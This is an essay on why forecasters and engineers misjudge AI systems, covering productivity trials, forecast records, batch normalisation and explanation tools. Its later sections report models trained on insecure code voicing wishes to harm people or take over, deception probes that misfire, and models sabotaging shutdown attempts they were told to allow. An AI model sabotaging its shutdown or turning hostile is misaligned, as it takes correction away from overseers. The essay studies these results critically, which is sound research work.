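METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested programmers' beliefs about their tools in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor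 with built-in AI.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. It had in fact increased it by 19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates look like this:

| Source of estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
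| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The 95% range for the increase in task time runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but a saving of 20% is very hard to reconcile with the data. The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long each task took, so their overall impression contradicted those records.

These developers used AI but did not build it, so their mistake is weak evidence about how well people who train models understand them. The machine-learning experts are more relevant because they included people from leading AI companies. They knew the study's design and METR offered to pay them for accuracy, yet they predicted a time saving of 38%, which was further off than the developers' prediction. But the tool's effect depended on the particular developers and projects as well as on the model, so even an expert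 who knew exactly which bugs Claude could fix might have got it wrong.

By early 2026, the 2025 result was probably out of date. METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect at all, but METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the data:

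- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.
- Some participants left tasks unfinished when the draw ruled out AI. One finished none of them.

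Tasks had also become harder to time because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and gave only very weak evidence for the size of any improvement since early 2025.

The evidence about people who build AI comes mostly from their own impressions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) mentions a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. They may be right, since they use newer tools and work on different projects than the first group of developers METR studied. But those developers made the same kind of estimate, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

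### Underclaiming

Researchers who are wary of hype can make the opposite mistake. The language researcher Samuel Bowman argued in a 2022 paper, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, that his colleagues often described the failures of language systems in ways that made them seem weaker than they were. One of his examples was a 2017 test in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages that systems had to answer questions about. The systems of the time did badly. Later papers kept citing the result as if it described current systems, although newer ones did much better.

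Bowman accepted that hype is a problem and that the researchers meant well. But he argued that if researchers say a system can't do something and the public can see that it can, people will have less reason to believe their warnings about harm the system is already doing, such as biased screening of job applicants. Researchers who underestimate current systems will also be slower to prepare for stronger ones. His examples show that underclaiming happens, but not that it is more common than hype, and a critic could reply that exaggeration has more money behind it. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown could easily become another example of underclaiming if engineers cite it today without the date, because it is a sound result about the tools of early 2025.

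Even an up-to-date test can underestimate a model, because the score depends on how the tester asks. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They gave a version of GPT-3 multi-step arithmetic word problems. When they asked for the answer directly, it got 17.7% right on one standard collection. When they put "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer, let it write out its reasoning, and asked for the final answer in a second request, it got 78.7% right. On a harder collection, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

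The researchers had not trained the model any further, so it already had the ability. Others had shown that large models do better at such problems when the request includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. Surprisingly, one general sentence produced much of the same improvement. An irrelevant phrase such as "Abrakadabra!" did not help, and even the successful sentence did not improve the model's answers to common-sense questions.

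An engineer who had measured 17.7% could correctly have told users to expect about that score from direct questions, but would have been wrong by about 60 points to conclude that the model could not do the arithmetic. A low score shows what a model does under one set of instructions, but is weak evidence of what it would do under better ones. Shortcuts can make a high score overstate what a model can do.

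### A forecast overtaken within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came third out of 421 people in a survey that asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025. On January 14, 2026, she published forecasts for the end of that year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. One was for the 50% time horizon, METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Record time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give just under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and gave a likely range of 15 to 40 hours.

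In February, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", and she now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, and the lower end would have meant almost no progress. Cotra gave more weight to what AI agents had already done. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), each of which would take a person weeks or months. With ten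 months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

Her January post also included ten less technical forecasts. In each of five areas, she named a task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August, she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models:

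| Area | Task she gave about 80% | Task she gave about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at a new card game: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple story game: probably done | Make an excellent one: not yet |
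| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics far ahead and video and logistics roughly on schedule. She warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

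### How did larger groups of forecasters do?

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of the survey in which Cotra came third. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

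| Measure | When the survey began | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software bugs fixed | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
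| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents predicted benchmark results well for people who expected very fast progress. They had some luck with the mathematics problems, because shortly after the survey began, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% on them. This made the question much easier for anyone who answered later.

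Some of the forecasting errors had little to do with AI itself. Several respondents expected low published scores on the cybersecurity tasks because they wrongly thought companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking. An outdated starting figure also distorted the revenue forecast. Even measured from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year when many respondents expected it to double or triple.

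Forecasts made earlier were much further off. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in AI and other fields, along with "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), to predict a range of events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what had happened by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

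Knowing the field evidently helped with these four questions, but not overall. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 settled questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Expert forecasts for 2026 also look too low so far. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about a stricter time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

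The previous summer, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the same panel had given AI a 10% chance by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030, of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reported that the problem, "as written, is solved," though the solution relied on an outside force that many mathematicians had not had in mind. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needed no such force. One miss is weak evidence, but together with the Olympiad result, it suggests that experts expected too little from AI in mathematics in particular.

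### Do the errors lean one way?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who expected developments slightly too soon. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

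How well experts predict AI progress depends on the period. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might automate AI research. When the AI Futures Project graded it in early 2026, measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the best model had fixed 74.5% of the bugs in a software test by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85%. Judged at that point, some of the best-known forecasters had expected too much progress.

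In November 2026, several of the same forecasters reported an error in the other direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, mostly because AI was speeding up the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of their scenario, and called it "very unexpected". The size of the reversal is uncertain, because the two gradings measure different things and METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

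Many recent forecasts about AI were too low, but these errors may share a cause. If AI research speeds up, forecasts about mathematics, software and revenue can all be too low for that reason, so fifty such misses add little evidence beyond the first few. They are good evidence that people failed to foresee the acceleration of 2026, but much weaker evidence that people will always tend to underestimate AI.

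In predicting what AI will do, the kind of task matters at least as much as the date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's usual ones, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, it was shorter than on METR's. One plausible reason is that a model can keep testing and revising its work when success is easy to check. A person who pictures a single level of "coding ability" won't foresee this difference. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs is also easy to check, and AI progressed faster there than forecast. Success is harder to check in wedding planning and in much of the work in METR's first trial, where the code had to satisfy demanding human reviewers.

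Forecasts about society have done worse than forecasts about the technology, at least in one prominent case. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, had mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly had not. Revenue, which forecasters underestimated, and public concern, which they overestimated, were also among the biggest misses in the survey for 2025.

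People who forecast the field well may not be as good at forecasting a particular system. Respondents in that survey predicted the best score any company's model would reach, in some cases averaged over hundreds of tasks, and scores like that tend to follow a trend. An engineer about to release a product needs to know how one model will do on one kind of input, and there may be no trend to extend. For example, you couldn't tell from Opus 5.5's overall figure of 49% how differently it did at flagging abusive comments and identifying dog breeds.

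Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, but her forecasts for 2026 were too low. A simple rule such as "raise every forecast, because experts underestimate AI" would therefore not have worked in both years. If she had lowered her 2026 forecasts because of the 2025 results, they would have been even further off.

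## Why do people who understand the code misjudge the behaviour?

Engineers can know every line of a training program and still misjudge the model it produces. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The models then produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world, even in conversations unrelated to code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, add that this hostility did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, although the answers were the same. Betley and colleagues had chosen the data and the procedure themselves, but knowing both was not enough to predict the result. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the company's efforts to shape its models' character as "more of an art than a science".

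This explains why engineers fail to foresee some behaviour, but not why they confidently expect the wrong behaviour. Those expectations may come from a program's name, experience with people, an explanation that sounds right, or the few cases the engineer has tried.

### Misleading names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown, and may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 performs some part of understanding. The program runs the same way under either name, but a programmer who reads "UNDERSTAND" every day may start to expect it to do things nobody wrote it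 to do, such as coping with a sentence phrased in a new way.

According to Paine's (2009) summary of his paper, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. McDermott also wrote that most people in AI were aware of the pitfalls and did good work despite them. His paper is therefore decent evidence that some researchers misled themselves, but it can't show how many.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) listed misleading names among four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The other three are the beliefs that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, that tasks which are easy for people are easy for machines, and that intelligence does not depend on having a body. Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint to the names of benchmarks. People who hear that a program beat humans on the General Language Understanding Evaluation,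 a well-known collection of language tests, will naturally conclude that the program understands language. Yet BERT did well on MNLI, one of the tests in the collection, while failing to distinguish who had called whom.

Mitchell concedes that experts may use words like "read" and "think" as shorthand, but argues that the words can unconsciously shape experts' expectations too. This is plausible, but she reports no test of it. Neither she nor McDermott ran a direct test, such as giving two groups of engineers the same program under different names and asking them to predict where it fails.

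In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe a confusion between two meanings of "generalization". In machine learning, the word technically means that a model does well on a held-out test, but in ordinary speech it also means doing well in new settings. An engineer who has shown the first and assumes the second will overestimate the system. They also object to the phrase "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer", because dermatologists have to cope with changing conditions that the classifier's test did not include.

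Distrusting names can also mislead engineers. In mid-2021, Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that had proved hardest for machines, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Renaming a program G0034 removes one reason to expect too much of it, but an engineer still has to test it to find out what it can do.

### Judging a model as if it were a person

Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because people learn arithmetic first. A language model doesn't learn subjects in that order, so a correct answer to a hard question is weaker evidence that it can answer easier ones. Experts have also used human effort to judge what AI can do. Mitchell quotes Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either then or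 soon.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people extrapolate from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the team used a program to find pairs that probably would, and collected 18,972 judgments. They trained BERT on these judgments to predict how people would react to other pairs. It predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

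Some of these extrapolations were wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to a question about income and saving became more confident that the model could do a short arithmetic problem. Meta's Llama-2 answered the question about income and saving correctly but got the arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one problem but not in another with almost the same wording.

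Mistakes like these can make a better model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users may correctly give A only arithmetic problems but trust B with all three kinds. If they give B equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's confidence matched the models' answers. These are three of them:

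| Model | Score when right and wrong answers count equally | Score when wrong answers count 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models in the first column and worst in the second, and the team concluded that larger models can give people false confidence. The scoring method makes this conclusion doubtful. A right answer adds b to the score, where b is a person's confidence in the answer (as predicted by BERT), and a wrong answer adds α × (1 − b), where α is the weight on wrong answers. The team then divided each model's total by the highest total possible for that model.

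When α is 99, nearly the whole score comes from the wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people had roughly 62% confidence in its wrong answers, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. Because of the division, the score also doesn't reflect how many wrong answers there were. Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 questions wrong and users accept 61% of those wrong answers, while another gets 20 wrong and users accept 62%. Users will accept about 30 wrong answers from the first model and 12 from the second, yet the second gets the lower score.

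GPT-4's good score in the first column is also weak evidence that people understand larger models better. Someone who was 62% confident in every answer would score 0.48 with a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.57 with one that is right 80% of the time. The individual failures are real, but the ranking is a poor guide to which models people misjudge most.

The participants were paid respondents on Prolific, not engineers, and they saw one answer at a time from an unnamed model. Lay people may also judge AI somewhat differently than they judge each other. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an AI had done. Without feedback, they expected an AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected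 the AI's performance to vary less between topics. Feedback corrected much of this, but after 16 sets they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than a similarly accurate person.

The evidence about engineers is indirect. Ng's rule shows that at least one expert reasoned from what people find easy, and the old belief that image networks recognise shapes as people do was a similar inference. But engineers can look up a model's results subject by subject, so they have less need to extrapolate from a single answer. They also know famous counterexamples, such as the models Marks and colleagues mention that had advanced mathematical abilities but said 9.11 was greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

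### Why does batch normalisation work?

Engineers can use a method successfully for years while believing a false explanation of why it works. The best-documented case is batch normalisation, which made deep networks much faster to train. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the technique together with an explanation of why it worked.

Training adjusts all the layers of a deep network at once, so each layer has to learn from inputs that keep changing as the earlier layers change. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and blamed it for slow training. Their remedy uses the small batches of examples in which engineers usually feed data to a network. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's values x across the batch and computes:

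x̂ = (x − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation)

y = γx̂ + β

Whatever the earlier layers do, x̂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can restore the original scale if that works better.

Batch normalisation cut the number of training steps an image network needed to reach 72.2% accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. The network needed only 2.1 million when the researchers also made other changes, including larger adjustments at each step.

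The evidence for the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on handwritten digits, with and without normalisation, and plotted the inputs to one "typical" unit. With normalisation, the inputs were steadier and the network learned faster, but this doesn't show that the steadiness caused the faster learning. Normalisation also let them train a deep network with an older type of unit, which had failed without it. They wrote that this "verified" the benefit of reducing internal covariate shift, but it is only further evidence that the method works and doesn't show why.

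Lipton and Steinhardt used the paper that introduced batch normalization as an example of speculation in the guise of explanation. The paper never specified how to measure internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs, so nobody could say exactly what it claimed. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) likewise noted that such a vague idea is hard to falsify. Other researchers repeated the idea anyway, and Lipton and Steinhardt quote a later paper that called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

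#### The experiment with noise

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the 2015 explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of a standard image network: one without normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation. The noise shifted and stretched every unit's values differently at each step, which made the layers' inputs even less stable than in the network without normalisation. If the explanation were right, the noisy network should have lost the benefit of normalisation. Instead, it learned almost as well as the normalised network and much better than the one without normalisation.

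However, the same noise stopped the ordinary network from learning at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. A defender of the original explanation could reply that normalisation protects the network against them.

A second measurement is harder to dismiss. The team calculated each layer's training adjustment before and after the earlier layers had changed. If batch normalisation reduced internal covariate shift, the two adjustments should have been more similar with it than without it, but they were often less similar. In a simplified 25-layer network, they were nearly identical without normalisation and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalised network still learned far better.

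Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the network's error change more smoothly as its parameters change, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and with proofs that hold under certain conditions. Other forms of normalisation, which made the layers' inputs less stable than they were without normalisation, worked about as well and had a similar smoothing effect. The new explanation is better supported than the old one but incomplete. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also derives the smoothing effect only for certain situations. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a more specific account for residual networks, whose connections can skip layers. In this account, normalisation makes training favour shorter paths through the network at first.

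#### A false explanation of a working method

Batch normalisation worked throughout, and by 2018 most deep-learning models used it by default. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) still called internal covariate shift the most widespread explanation of why it worked. The mistaken explanation mattered only when someone used it to predict something new. An engineer who trusted it would have expected the noisy network to fail and rejected other forms of normalisation that work equally well.

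This is much better evidence about engineers than studies of online workers, because the people who proposed and repeated the explanation built such networks themselves. But it is only one case, and Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately took their examples from researchers they admired and didn't try to balance the sample, so we can't tell from those examples how common the problem is.

Steinhardt and his co-author included themselves in their criticism. Steinhardt had once written that high dimensionality gives an attacker "more room to construct attacks", without running an experiment to measure the effect. The two later wrote that they had wanted to convey intuitions that mattered to their work, and had been reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative. Success can also keep people from testing a belief, as it probably did with the assumption that tiny changes to an image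 would not affect a good classifier.

### Seeing only the cases you try

Suppose a model fails on every input with some property, and 1% of real inputs have it. An engineer who tries 100 random inputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the failure. In practice, people try the inputs that occur to them. If the property never occurs to them, they can try 10,000 inputs and still miss the failure. This is one reason teams write weak tests.

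Feedback of this kind corrects overestimates better than underestimates. Vafa and colleagues assume that people give a model the tasks they expect it to do well. An engineer who overestimates a model at some task will therefore use it and have a chance to see it fail. One who underestimates it will do the task some other way and won't see that the model could have done it. Low expectations can therefore outlast several generations of models, unless a colleague or a published result corrects them.

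Researchers can also misjudge a system when they have seen it in only a narrow range of cases. Druce's team had at first seen their Amidar agent only in familiar situations. A more recent example involves probes, small programs that check a language model's internal activity for signs of deception. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published probes on honest material: sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model recited or translated on request. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive. Someone who had tested them only on lies and ordinary honest answers could easily have believed that they detected lying. Their makers had acknowledged that the probes might respond to the topic of deception instead.

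Researchers can also influence what they see. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn language, but when he reviewed his recordings of every session, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. An engineer who rewords a request until a model succeeds, and then remembers only the success, risks a similar mistake.

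Engineers almost certainly see a selected set of cases. None of these studies compared engineers who chose their own cases with engineers who were given random ones, so it is unclear how much of their error comes from the selection.

### Do human comparisons help with modern models?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah recommend thinking about AI assistants in human terms because they think this often predicts behaviour well. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They advise predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would respond that way. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked may well be malicious, whereas someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.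 They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

This fits the insecure-code results, which are puzzling if you think training only teaches a model to write certain code. There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that a model that had become hostile in this way had an internal pattern that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how badly the model behaved. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models represent emotions just as detectably before assistant training as after it, and takes this as support for using psychological concepts to study them.

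But the theory is hard to refute. When a model outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is imitating a knowledgeable assistant but lacks the ability to do it properly. If humanlike answers support the theory and strange ones count as failed imitation, few answers can count against it. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is. It also describes how a model will approach a task, not whether it will succeed, so it does little to help an engineer find the error boundary.

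Other researchers think that their colleagues read human motives into models too readily. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made this criticism in 2025 of research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They did not deny that models might scheme, but found too many anecdotes and too few control conditions. Gupta and colleagues extended the criticism in 2026 to research on deception, self-preservation and the hostility that followed training on insecure code, and added experiments of their own:

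- They scored the same set of model answers in several ways. Depending on the AI model that did the scoring and the exact cut-off, between 3.7% and 12.9% of the answers counted as misaligned.
- They trained a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences. Afterwards, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, so a similar rate after training on insecure code would not by itself point to a malicious character.

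Someone who believes the persona theory could reply that unpopular tastes suggest a contrarian character. That may be right, but it also shows how easily people can fit the theory to a new result.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Gupta and colleagues do not reject human comparisons. They distinguish a model's behaviour from its effects and its causes, and they want experiments that change a suspected cause before anyone claims that it explains the behaviour. They also discuss the objections that words like "deception" help researchers see what to look for, and that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous, as it was when demands for more proof delayed tobacco regulation. They reply that people can act on weak evidence without describing it as strong.

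A fair test would ask two groups of researchers, one using the persona theory and one not, to predict the results of new training experiments, and then score both groups. Marks and colleagues mostly explain results that were already known, which is a weaker test.

Engineers who misjudge a model's motive can choose the wrong fix. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it. The researchers who ran it considered self-preservation as the reason, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' tendency to finish their task. If that is the cause, clearer instructions should solve much of the problem, but they would leave the cause in place if a model really were trying to preserve itself.

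## Do explanation tools correct engineers' beliefs?

Engineers can use software designed to explain why a model behaves as it does. Most of these tools produce post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method analyzes the trained model and identifies which parts of an input mattered for its answer. If the tools work, they should correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a network detects pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs.

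### What does an explanation contain?

Suppose a lender's model estimates a 60% risk that an applicant won't repay a loan. The applicant has missed payments in the past and has high debt. An engineer asks the model about the same applicant without one or both of these features:

| Missed payments | High debt | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

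Together, missed payments and high debt add 50 percentage points. SHAP, a popular explanation tool, divides this total between the two features using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the features in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Missed payments add 20 points if they come first and 40 if they come second, so their share is 30. High debt adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. Engineers call these shares feature attributions.

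The two-number summary is easy to misread. An engineer might think that without the missed payments the risk would be 60 − 30 = 30%, but the table shows 20%. Two numbers can't convey everything in the table's four rows. In practice the engineer sees only the summary, because a model with 20 yes-or-no features would need a table of over a million rows.

The alternative is a model simple enough to interpret directly. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an engineer can see the whole model by plotting one curve per feature. In its basic form, a GAM can't represent cases where one feature changes the effect of another.

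### What did data scientists miss?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether explanation tools help data scientists notice common problems. They interviewed six data scientists about their work, then built six typical problems into an exercise. In it, eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model, trained on 1994 US census data, that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM with its curves, and five had SHAP explanations of a more complex model.

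| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Education appears twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 of 11 |

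Nobody needs a chart to find the two problems at the top. Participants had 44 chances in total to find the other four and did so 11 times, even though a question directed them to the affected feature each time and any expression of doubt counted as a find. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0, on a scale from 1 to 7.

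The charts of age correctly showed that, because of the planted error, the model rated people aged 38 as more likely to have a high income. One participant noticed this and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's for age, and reported complete confidence. But the test and the model used the same corrupted data, so their results would have matched whether or not the ages were right.

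Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the charts showed them for a reason. Two others stopped trusting their tool and made little use of it. The study had no group working without a tool, so it doesn't show whether people would have found more or fewer problems on their own.

Kaur's team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts on which the team had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as confident in the explanations as those who saw the correct charts, and about as willing to deploy the model. Of all respondents, roughly two thirds considered the model ready to deploy.

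Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half got it completely wrong, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. These figures probably exaggerate the confusion, because a person can use a chart sensibly without being able to define its axis. The willingness to deploy a model based on scrambled charts is more worrying.

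Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy. Experience was correlated with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). Kaur and colleagues call this link strong, but experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation. One respondent with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in the false charts.

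### Do the tools describe the model?

Someone who reads a chart perfectly can still be misled if the chart has little to do with the model. Tools for image networks often produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that describes what the network has learned should then change completely.

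Maps from two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Two simpler methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, and GradCAM, which works with larger regions. Other methods gave mixed results. After randomising many layers, the team could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the Integrated Gradients maps, but the maps now mixed up evidence for the answer with evidence against it.

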